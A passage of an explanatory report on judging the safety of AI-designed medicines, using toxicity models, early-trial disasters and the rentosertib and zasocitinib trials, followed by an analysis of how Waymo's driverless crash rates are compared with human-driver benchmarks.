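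| Phase 3 | Less common side effects, and moderate increases in common illnesses | Harm to fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000, and harm that takes years |

### Predicting toxicity by computer

A design program can propose far more molecules than chemists could make, so developers first use software to discard those that are likely to be toxic. Engineers train a toxicity model on molecules that laboratories or doctors have already tested. They describe each molecule in numbers that record, for example, which chemical groups it contains, and attach a label such as "harmed the liver" or "did not." They adjust the model's settings until its predictions match the labels, then check it on molecules they held back from training.

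Predictions of harm to the heart are among the most accurate. Many drugs that disturb the heartbeat do so by blocking hERG, a channel through which potassium leaves heart cells. Laboratories have measured this blocking in a dish for thousands of molecules. Given one molecule that blocks hERG and one that does not, the better models rank the blocker as riskier roughly 85 to 90 percent of the time on public benchmarks. But drugs that block hERG are not always dangerous. The blood-pressure drug verapamil blocks it but rarely disturbs the heartbeat in this way, because it also blocks a calcium channel, which offsets the effect.

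Liver injury is harder to predict. The labels used to train models come mostly from reports on about a thousand marketed drugs, and doctors often disagree about whether a drug caused an injury. Published models commonly classify 70 to 80 percent of drugs correctly, and usually fewer when researchers test them on drugs from another source. Prediction is difficult partly because liver injury depends on the dose, on the substances the body converts the drug into, and sometimes on the patient's immune system. A model that uses only the molecule's structure has no data on these factors. Its training data also come mainly from drugs that passed animal tests and human trials, so they include few molecules that failed.

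Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed molecules would harm the liver. A model flags 80 of them, along with 180 of the 900 harmless ones. The developers discard the flagged molecules and keep the other 740, of which 20 are harmful. The share of harmful molecules has fallen from 10 percent to 2.7 percent. This screening is very useful for deciding which molecules to make in the laboratory, but it isn't enough evidence to justify giving one to a volunteer.

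The model does worse on unfamiliar chemistry. If engineers choose the test molecules at random, most will closely resemble molecules in the training data, so the test is easy. A stricter test keeps whole families of molecules that share a core structure out of the training data, and scores usually drop. If the model in the example caught only 50 of the 100 harmful molecules, 6.5 percent of the molecules it didn't flag would be harmful.

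Generative design can make toxicity predictions less reliable. The software proposes many molecules and keeps those with the best predicted scores, which favors molecules that are safe but also those that the toxicity model wrongly rates as safe. A more extensive search can turn up more of these misjudged molecules. Laboratory tests can catch them because cells react to the actual molecule, however unusual its structure.

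### Cell and animal tests

Chemists make the most promising molecules and expose cells to them, looking for cell death, damaged DNA and blocked heart ion channels. They then give the best candidate to animals, usually one rodent species and one other, such as dogs or monkeys. The main result is the highest dose that causes no harmful effect. Developers traditionally divided that dose by a safety factor to choose the first human dose.

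Animal tests detect many of the toxic effects that drugs have in people, but miss many others. *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson and colleagues, 2000) covers 150 drugs that were toxic in people. Animal tests had given a matching warning for 71 percent of the human toxicities. Tests in rodents alone had done so for 43 percent, and tests in other species alone for 63 percent. Because the study included only drugs that had harmed people, these figures do not measure how often animal tests stop drugs that would have been safe for people.

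### How two drugs got past the early filters

Two drugs designed without AI passed these filters and still injured healthy volunteers. The first was TGN1412, an antibody from the German company TeGenero, which was tested in the British trial that one of Schneier's readers recalled. TeGenero hoped to treat leukemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28.

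Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg of the antibody per kilogram of body weight. On March 13, 2006, six men in a London hospital received 0.1 mg per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose. Staff began the infusions about ten minutes apart. Within about 90 minutes the men's immune systems began releasing huge amounts of inflammatory signals, and all six suffered organ failure. They survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

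Later research explained why the reaction had not appeared in the earlier tests. The T cells mainly responsible for it carry CD28 in humans, but the corresponding cells in the monkeys do not. Human cells in a dish had not reacted either, because the original tests used the antibody in solution and the cells respond strongly only when it is fixed to a surface. The dose was also less cautious than it seemed, since by later estimates it was enough to occupy about 90 percent of the men's CD28 receptors.

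In 2007 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, issued guidance on first human trials. When choosing the first dose of a drug with a risky mechanism, developers should consider the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect, as well as the highest dose that left animals unharmed. They should also give the drug to one volunteer and wait before treating the next. In the London trial, that wait alone would probably have limited the injuries to one man.

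The second drug, BIA 10-2474, caused no serious harm even in the first people who took it. The pill, from the Portuguese company Bial, blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. The first volunteers, in Rennes, France, took single doses of up to 100 mg, or 20 mg a day for ten days. In January 2016 six men began taking 50 mg a day. One fell ill on the fifth day and went to hospital, and the next morning staff gave the other five another dose. The man in hospital died a week later, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms.

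Other companies had tested FAAH blockers without such injuries, so blocking FAAH was probably not the cause. Van Esbroeck and colleagues (*Science*, 2017) found that the drug also blocked several other enzymes that process fats in human nerve cells. This is a plausible explanation for the injuries, but nobody has proved it. The men were also taking far more than they needed to block FAAH completely, so the extra drug could add risk but hardly any benefit.

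Waiting a day after dosing the first volunteer would not have helped in Rennes, because the harm took several days of dosing to appear. The EMA therefore revised its guidance in 2017 to cover the later stages of first-in-human trials more closely. Under the revised guidance, developers should justify the highest dose they plan to give, review the results from one group before treating the next, and specify in advance which events will stop the trial.

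A toxicity model would probably have failed to predict the danger of TGN1412 because its training data would have included few if any similar antibodies. Software that compared BIA 10-2474 with many enzymes might have helped identify which additional ones to test in the laboratory. Developers of an AI-designed drug therefore have to investigate both whether acting on its target is safe in humans and what else the drug acts on.

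### Rentosertib from target to phase 2

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), is the most thoroughly tested medicine so far for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. IPF scars the lungs, and patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis. The two standard drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the decline but do not reverse it.

Insilico's target-finding program ranked proteins by combining data from scarred tissue with scientific literature, patents, maps of how proteins interact and signs of a link to aging. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), TNIK ranked first among the proteins the company considered in one class. TNIK is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off. It was a new target for lung scarring, but *AI Meets IPF*, a post by the company's researchers on Springer Nature Communities, notes that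 cancer researchers had studied it for years.

A second program then generated molecules to fit the pocket in TNIK where the enzyme binds its fuel. One part of the molecule forms a bond with the rim of the pocket, and a water-repelling part fills the space deeper inside, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Human chemists made and tested the shortlisted molecules, according to Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*. Insilico says its drug projects typically make only 60 to 200 molecules each. Finding the candidate took about 18 months.

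The candidate reduced scarring in animals. In phase 1, researchers compared it with placebo in 78 healthy people. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it was safe and tolerable and that a separate Chinese trial had similar results. The phase 2a trial, at 22 centers in China, randomly assigned 71 patients to placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who received what. Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the main safety results.

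| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Patients with any adverse event | 12 (71%) | 13 (72%) | 15 (83%) | 15 (83%) |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 3 (18%) | 2 (11%) | 4 (22%) | 7 (39%) |

An adverse event is any medical problem during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it, which is why most placebo patients had one. Insilico emphasizes that overall rates were similar across the groups, but serious events were about twice as common on the top dose as on placebo. If the drug had no effect on serious events, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in that direction about 15 percent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence of either harm or safety.

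The liver needs particular attention. According to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a statement from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, mild to moderate liver abnormalities and diarrhea each affected 14.8 percent of patients, which matches 8 of the 54 who took rentosertib. The problems went away when patients stopped taking it. AJMC reports that liver toxicity and diarrhea were also the most common reasons patients stopped treatment. About half the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, which can both cause liver abnormalities, so rentosertib may not have caused every case. The combination could also harm the liver more than either drug alone.

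### How strong the lung result is

Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL over 12 weeks in patients on the top dose and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo. This difference of 118.7 mL attracted attention. Untreated patients typically lose about 200 mL a year, so a gain of this size would be a major advance if it lasted.

The groups were very small, however. The 95 percent range was 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Each range extends about 87.5 mL and 95.9 mL from its average, so the margin for the gap, treating the groups as independent, is:

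√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

The gap could therefore be anywhere from about −11 to 248 mL. That range just includes zero, so the trial alone does not establish that the top dose works better than placebo. The top dose also looked best of the three, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate an effect.

A single bad measurement can matter in groups this small. *AI Meets IPF* mentions a patient on placebo whose lung capacity differed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment. An error of 600 mL in one patient's starting value would shift the average for 17 patients by 35 mL, more than the decline reported for placebo. The researchers also ran the analysis without this patient and one from the lowest-dose group.

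One of the analyses filled in missing measurements by assuming that patients who dropped out would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed. That assumption is doubtful for patients who stopped because of liver trouble. However, blood tests showed falling levels of a protein involved in making scar tissue, most clearly at the highest dose, and the fall was larger in patients whose breathing improved. This fits how the drug is meant to work, although the researchers planned these tests as exploratory.

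### What the treated patients can rule out

Only 54 people took rentosertib in this trial. If none of them suffered a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 5.4 percent. For the 18 people on the top dose, the limit is about 15 percent. A harm that affects 1 patient in 100 had only a 42 percent chance of appearing among the 54, and one that affects 1 in 1,000 had a 5 percent chance. The phase 1 volunteers provide little evidence about harm that develops slowly in the lungs or liver, because they were healthy and researchers studied them only briefly.

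The phase 3 trial will narrow these limits. It compares one daily dose with placebo for 52 weeks in about 320 patients. The trial has 47 centers in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The first dose was given on September 9, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that follows the field. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for main results. AIAIAI.FYI reports that a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial starts if everything goes well.

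With half of the 320 patients taking the drug, the margin of error on the difference in lung capacity between the two groups should shrink from 130 mL to about 43 mL if patients vary no more over a year than they did over 12 weeks. They will probably vary more, but a true benefit of more than 100 mL should still be clear. If none of the 160 treated patients has a given side effect, the trial would rule out rates above about 1.9 percent. If none of the 54 patients treated in phase 2a had it either, the limit would fall to about 1.4 percent.

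By the Hy's law rule of thumb, if none of those 214 patients developed jaundice from liver injury, the risk of dying or needing a transplant because of such injury would probably be below about 0.14 percent, or 1 in 700. Patients with IPF could reasonably accept that uncertainty if the drug restored lung capacity.

All the phase 3 centers are in China. The company's researchers consider the phase 2a patients similar to IPF patients elsewhere, and a separate phase 2a trial was planned for 60 people in the United States. Until such a trial has results, applying the existing evidence to other populations depends on that similarity, including in the genes that affect how patients process the drug and in the other medicines they take.

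### Zasocitinib and a much larger test

Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, has gone through far more testing. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals in immune cells. Takeda reports two main phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 participants in 21 countries. Participants took zasocitinib, a placebo or an older psoriasis pill called apremilast. The results below are from week 16.

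| Result | Trial | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | First | 71% | 32% | 11% |
| | Second | 69% | 30% | 13% |
| At least 90% improvement in severity score | First | 61% | 17% | 5% |
| | Second | 52% | 16% | 4% |
| Complete clearance on that score | First | 33% | 3% | 0.7% |
| | Second | 25% | 4% | 1% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large in two separate trials. Zasocitinib also beat deucravacitinib, a TYK2 blocker already sold as Sotyktu, in a direct comparison reported in June (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). More than 2.5 times as many patients had completely clear skin at week 16 on zasocitinib as on deucravacitinib (RTTNews, 2026, *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial*). The benefit also seems to last. In one of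 the main trials, up to 93 percent of the patients who responded by week 24 still had clear skin at week 52.

The most common side effects were upper respiratory infections (10.1 percent), acne (6.5 percent) and colds (6.2 percent). Takeda found no new safety signals. Its summary lists no placebo rates next to these figures, so readers can't tell from them how many of the infections the drug caused. Psoriasis patients may take such a pill for decades, so researchers should look for more serious infections and cancers, which blocking part of the immune system could in principle cause.

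The comparison with placebo lasted only 16 weeks. If 1 patient in 200 has a heart attack each year without the drug, researchers would expect only about 1.5 heart attacks among 1,000 patients in that time, too few to notice a doubling. Takeda's long-term study follows about 2,100 people, some for up to three years, so it will reveal unusual injuries much better than the short trials. But everyone in it takes zasocitinib, so researchers have to compare rates of common illnesses with those in other patients' records.

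The FDA accepted the application in September 2026 under priority review, its faster track, and the EMA is also reviewing the drug. Good treatments for psoriasis already exist, so regulators have another reason to be strict about side effects. Still, the trials of nearly 3,000 patients, the large benefit and the experience with deucravacitinib favor approval, unless the full data contain harms missing from Takeda's summary.

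### The dispute over the label

Zasocitinib could be the first drug with an AI connection to win full FDA approval. Peter Tummino, president of research at Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. He also says in *Integrating AI as a Human-Guided Tool in Translational Science*, an article in The Scientist that Nimbus sponsored, that AI does not make the company's final decisions about targets.

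The program began in 2016 with the software company Schrödinger. Much of its computing was physics-based simulation, which calculates how a small change to a molecule affects how tightly it binds to the target. The calculation is based on the forces between atoms rather than on patterns in earlier examples, as in machine learning. Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* explains that the team needed this precision because the main pocket of TYK2 is almost identical to those of three related enzymes, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3. The team eventually targeted a different, regulatory part of TYK2.

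Takeda's program lead, Graham Heap, gives AI more credit. He told Dermatology Times that it can massively increase the number of compounds researchers design and screen. Both accounts can be true, because Nimbus combined simulation with machine learning. The disagreement is over how much machine learning a drug needs to count as AI-designed.

The same problem arises with mprosevir, a Covid-19 drug that received conditional approval in China in 2026. Global Times' *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that a chemical screen of 49 billion compounds left more than 100 candidates, and an AI model reduced these to nine. Six proved highly active in the laboratory. If using AI to narrow down candidates counts as designing a medicine, then an AI-designed medicine is already on sale. Rentosertib is a much better example than either of the others if the AI must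 also have invented the molecule.

Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed should make no difference to the FDA's decision, since the trials tested the molecule directly. But so few AI-designed drugs are in late trials that including or excluding a single success can change the apparent record of AI in drug discovery.

### Candidates that failed

Most drugs fail in trials, including most of those discovered by AI. The reason a drug failed matters for judging its safety, since it may have caused harm or just not worked well enough.

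| Candidate | Developer and disease | Where it stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| REC-994 | Recursion; malformed blood vessels in the brain | After phase 2 | Lack of benefit: early promising signs on brain scans did not last |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI; eczema | Phase 2a | Lack of benefit: the cream was well tolerated but did not reduce itching or inflammation enough |
| EXS-21546 | Exscientia; cancer | Phase 1/2 | Both: the company doubted that it could reach an effective dose with an adequate safety margin |
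| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo; obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase 1 | Unclear: the drug did not meet the developers' criteria |

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that VRG50635, Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, later failed to move beyond an early trial. None of these candidates appears to have failed because it seriously injured volunteers, although few people took them.

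AI was involved in the failed drugs in very different ways. Recursion's image-analysis software suggested a new use for an old compound, REC-994. DSP-1181 was a new molecule, often called the first AI-designed one to enter human trials, but IntuitionLabs' *INS018_055 Phase IIa Results* notes that it acted on an already known serotonin receptor.

A molecule too weak to affect its target may cause few side effects and pass phase 1, then fail in phase 2. A good record in phase 1 can therefore come from well-designed molecules, weak ones, or a mixture of the two.

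### Success rates and who is counted

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) is the best-known count of trial results for these drugs. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, or about 88 percent, compared with the paper's historical average of 40 to 65 percent. In phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, close to the usual rate. Insilico's own researchers acknowledge in the *Nature Medicine* paper that AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 about as often as others.

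The advantage in phase 1 depends on the success rate used for comparison. If the true rate were the FDA's general figure of 70 percent, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed by chance about 4 percent of the time. That is some evidence of an advantage, but the result could easily reflect which drugs were counted, because companies announce successes more readily than cancellations. If just five more candidates had stopped without being counted, the rate would be 21 of 29, or 72 percent.

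The groups may also differ in other ways. A count of AI-discovered drugs can include repurposed compounds, which doctors may already know to be safe, and molecules for well-studied targets. "Success" usually means that the company moved the drug to the next phase. A young company with one product and impatient investors may do so with results that a large company would consider too weak. The count also depends on which drugs qualify as AI-discovered, and the zasocitinib dispute shows that this is partly subjective.

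A larger count, presented at a cancer conference in 2026, included 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies in human trials, according to IntuitionLabs. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and 8 had completed phase 2, though completing a phase does not mean the drug succeeded in it. Many of the others are still in earlier trials, so the 6.8 percent that completed phase 2 does not imply a 93 percent failure rate. Eight completed phase 2 programs are also too few to settle whether AI improves the odds that a drug works.

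### Does AI origin change the risk?

An AI-designed medicine may carry less risk partly because software can compare a proposed molecule with thousands of proteins and toxic substances before anyone makes it, and developers can choose the molecule most selective for its target. Takeda says that in laboratory tests, zasocitinib is more than a million times more selective for TYK2 than for the related JAK enzymes. Drugs that block several JAK enzymes carry FDA warnings about serious infections, heart attacks, cancer and blood clots. A more selective drug may avoid some of these harms, but the laboratory result does not prove that it will.

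The case for higher risk is mostly about novelty. Insilico, for example, hoped to find a target that others had overlooked. *AI Meets IPF* says that no targeted blocker of the company's target, TNIK, had reached human trials before, so doctors have no record of earlier drugs with the same action. Zasocitinib, by contrast, followed deucravacitinib, which works the same way. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* calls TNIK a well-characterized target, but that refers to laboratory knowledge rather than years of patients taking the drug.

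TNIK also takes part in many processes in the body. Insilico sees this as a chance to treat other diseases, but it also gives a TNIK blocker more ways to cause harm. *AI Meets IPF* cites a 2016 study that linked a mutation disabling the TNIK gene to intellectual disability. That link gives researchers a reason to ask about memory and thinking in a year-long trial. It doesn't show that rentosertib harms the brain, because blocking the enzyme in a 70-year-old is very different from lacking it from birth.

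A drug with an unfamiliar structure carries a separate risk, because toxicity models are least reliable on molecules unlike those in their training data. If a company uses the same model for all its candidates, as it may, a blind spot in the model can affect every drug it develops, just as a shared fault can affect every car in a fleet. But the laboratory tests and trials that follow do not depend on the model being right.

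Testing more drug candidates means running more trials that could seriously injure someone, even if each candidate is no riskier than a conventional drug. Insilico alone has nominated 31 candidates and received clearance for human trials of 13. If 1 in 50 new drugs seriously injured someone in its first trial, there would be two such trials a year with 100 new drugs and six with 300. More candidates should also produce more useful medicines, so this is not a reason to limit them. But hospitals and ethics committees would have to keep up the precautions introduced after London and Rennes across three times as many trials, with more commercial pressure to finish them quickly.

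The known cases do not support treating AI origin as a danger sign. TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 came from conventional research, and the AI-discovered drugs that failed seem to have failed mostly because they did not help patients. Someone approving a first human dose can learn more by asking whether any drug has acted on the target before, whether the animals' version of the target behaves like the human one, and which other proteins the molecule affects. By these criteria, an AI-designed molecule for a familiar target may be safer than a conventional one with a new mechanism.

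After phase 3, a drug's origin matters even less, because the trials have measured the common harms directly. It could still be a clue to harms too rare for the trials to reveal, since if a drug has a new target and an unfamiliar structure, there are no closely related drugs whose years on the market would have exposed them. Rentosertib would reach pharmacies with that disadvantage and, if phase 3 goes as planned, after treating perhaps a few hundred patients. Zasocitinib would have treated nearly 3,000 and could be compared with an older drug.

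## Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers

Analysts have to build a comparison group for a driverless taxi fleet from police records of human drivers' crashes, because there is no random assignment as in a drug trial. The choices they make in building it can change the result a great deal.

### Building the comparison

The analyst first chooses an outcome that is recorded in roughly the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. A plain count of crashes is unsuitable because driverless-car companies report contacts so slight that most people would drive on. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent of those that Waymo reports changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Counts of towed vehicles are also misleading, because companies tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is minor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang,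 2026) examined federal crash reports from all US operators and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, but 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Injuries and airbag deployments are better outcomes to compare. Waymo classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, so it cannot improve its figures by protecting only its own passengers.

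The analyst then divides the number of fleet cars in such crashes by the fleet's miles, and does the same for human drivers. Both rates must count vehicles, not crashes. The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so the national figures for 2022 are 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed cars per million miles therefore has a lower rate than human drivers, but would appear to have a higher one if compared with the figure of 1.9 crashes.

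Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates. It also adjusts for where in each county its cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. For a fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. If the fleet's own rate is 2.6, it is 7 percent below the unadjusted benchmark and 50 percent below the adjusted one. Late-night driving is riskier, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

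NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so the analyst next divides the police count by 0.68 to correct for them. Finally, the analyst calculates how much chance alone could have changed the result. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the fleet's data, because human drivers cover billions of miles in the same cities.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

The table gives Waymo's results for 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the car. Rates are crashed vehicles per million miles.

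| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The rounded rates in the last row hide how few crashes are behind it. Waymo also lists the difference as 55 fewer crashes and, more exactly, as 94.82 percent:

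expected crashes = 55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58

Waymo's crashes = 58 − 55 = 3

The 95 percent range for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85 to 99 percent. The reduction is very large even at the low end, but a few more crashes could change the estimate noticeably. Waymo uses police reports to decide which injuries were serious, and it marks a case "unknown" until it obtains the report. If three of these unknown cases turned out to be serious, the estimated reduction would drop to 90 percent.

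The count of serious crashes also seems not to have risen for a while. In data to December 2025, Waymo listed 35 fewer serious crashes than expected, a 92 percent reduction, which again implies 3 crashes against an expected 38. Its cars then drove another 100 million miles, apparently without another serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. Missing police reports may be part of the reason. But at its earlier rate, Waymo would have had only about two more, and the chance of none was about 17 percent, so the result isn't suspicious in itself.

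The figure for all injuries is much firmer. It is based on about 183 crashes, compared with 1,024 expected. Accounting only for chance, the reduction is between roughly 79 and 85 percent.

### Where the gain is large and where it is small

The overall figure combines very different results for different kinds of crash. These are the main types among injury crashes.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
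|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers, probably because a car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but can do little about the driver behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study by the insurers' research body IIHS, separated the two cases. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often.

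Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. For human-driven cars the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by robotaxis could explain the difference, since it would lead other vehicles to hit them more often. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars less often per mile than they hit human-driven ones, the opposite of what we would expect if abrupt braking were the cause.

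Waymo has so far shown little improvement over human drivers in head-on collisions. It had 9 that set off an airbag, against 13 expected for human drivers, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The percentages also vary by city, mostly because the human injury rate does. Waymo's injury rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and 71 percent in Phoenix, although its own rate is lower in Phoenix. An error in San Francisco's benchmark would strongly affect the overall comparison, since the company has driven about 30 percent of its miles there.

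### The insurers' study

IIHS, which had no stake in Waymo's success, published its study in July 2026. To account for unreported crashes, its researchers removed Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, rather than raising the human count. They kept crashes that set off an airbag but removed those in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

The researchers started with federal reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads, and cases where the automation was off or no crash had actually occurred. They judged 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough to report. Sixty-four of those serious crashes involved Waymo's cars with no human driver, which covered about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. IIHS puts this 68 percent below the human rate, which implies a human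 rate of about 4 per million miles. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59 to 75 percent. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 percent.

TechSpot attributes Waymo's slightly higher crash rate in Austin to limited mileage, because the company was still testing there and had not fully opened its service. Waymo's later data, covering 21 million miles in the city, show 84 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

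The San Francisco results are harder to explain. IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes there, its smallest reduction apart from Austin, while Waymo's own study found its largest reduction in injuries there. The two studies count different outcomes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If San Franciscans report fewer minor crashes than people elsewhere, the human crash rate will look too low and Waymo's advantage too small. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities, so its single national correction could be too high or too low for San Francisco.

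Waymo's own researchers had already studied nearly the same driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles to the end of January 2025. It found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a range of 87 to 99 percent, and no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types. For the rarer types, however, the study could have missed even a doubling of the crash rate.

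The two studies cover mostly the same miles, so IIHS's results are a check on Waymo's method and add little evidence about new driving. The check is reassuring because the two teams corrected for unreported crashes in opposite ways and both found about four-fifths fewer injury crashes. But both teams used Waymo's own mileage data and crash reports, so an error in those records would affect both results.

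The written descriptions in the reports do leave things out. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, whether a person would have called the police. In 237 of 512 reports that named a police agency in a separate field, the model's output was "no" because the description never mentioned the police. Researchers who used only the descriptions could miss serious crashes in the same way. If IIHS had missed a third of Waymo's serious crashes, the true count would be 96, and Waymo's rate would still be about half the human rate.

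IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. IIHS staff had to read hundreds of descriptions by hand, which Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as fleets grow. A regulator needs to learn within weeks if a software update has made cars more dangerous, but this study appeared a year and a half after the last crash it covered.

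### How much the objections take away

Critics can reasonably complain that Waymo chose the method and has since changed it. In release notes from March 2025, Waymo (2025) said it had begun to count crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which could only raise its own rate, and to adjust for location, which raises the human rate wherever its cars drive disproportionately in dense districts. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered the first 7.14 million miles and used a human benchmark of 2.80 injury crashes per million miles. The benchmark is now 3.77, partly because the mix of cities has changed. Waymo's present rate is still 76 percent below the old benchmark. The company also publishes the data behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation with different methods.

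The 32 percent correction accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Without it, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82 to 74 percent. The airbag figures, which contain no such correction, also show an 82 percent advantage.

Koopman's objection that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars is more serious. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles to test the part about old cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. Waymo's claim rate was therefore 8 percent of the general rate and 10 percent of the rate for newer cars. This means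 newer cars had about 20 percent fewer injury claims than the average car, a real reduction but far smaller than Waymo's. However, liability claims make a careful car look safer than it is, because they mostly leave out crashes that the other driver caused.

Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Researchers can simulate such a driver instead. BriefsFinance's *Waymo Built A New Model To Compare Its Robotaxis To Humans* (2026) describes a model Waymo developed with the Dutch university TU Delft to imitate a careful person in the seconds before a crash. It can show whether such a person would have avoided a particular collision. But careful people also get into fewer dangerous situations, which a model of the last few seconds does not capture.

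Unlike human-driven cars, robotaxis sometimes travel with no one inside who could get hurt, such as when they are on their way to a passenger. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was hurt in 14 percent of those with empty driverless cars, 44 percent of those with occupied driverless cars, and 66 percent of those with human-driven cars. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes. This estimate covers only how severe crashes are once they happen. Waymo also has fewer crashes, so its overall advantage does not shrink by 42 percent. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

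The table shows how each objection would change the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes. The figure for impaired drivers is invented, based on the assumption that they cause 30 percent of human injury crashes while driving a negligible share of the miles.

| Change to the comparison | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Newer cars only, with a rate 20% lower | 78% |
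| No impaired drivers | 74% |
| Empty cars hurt people as often as occupied ones | 72% |
| All four together | 27% |

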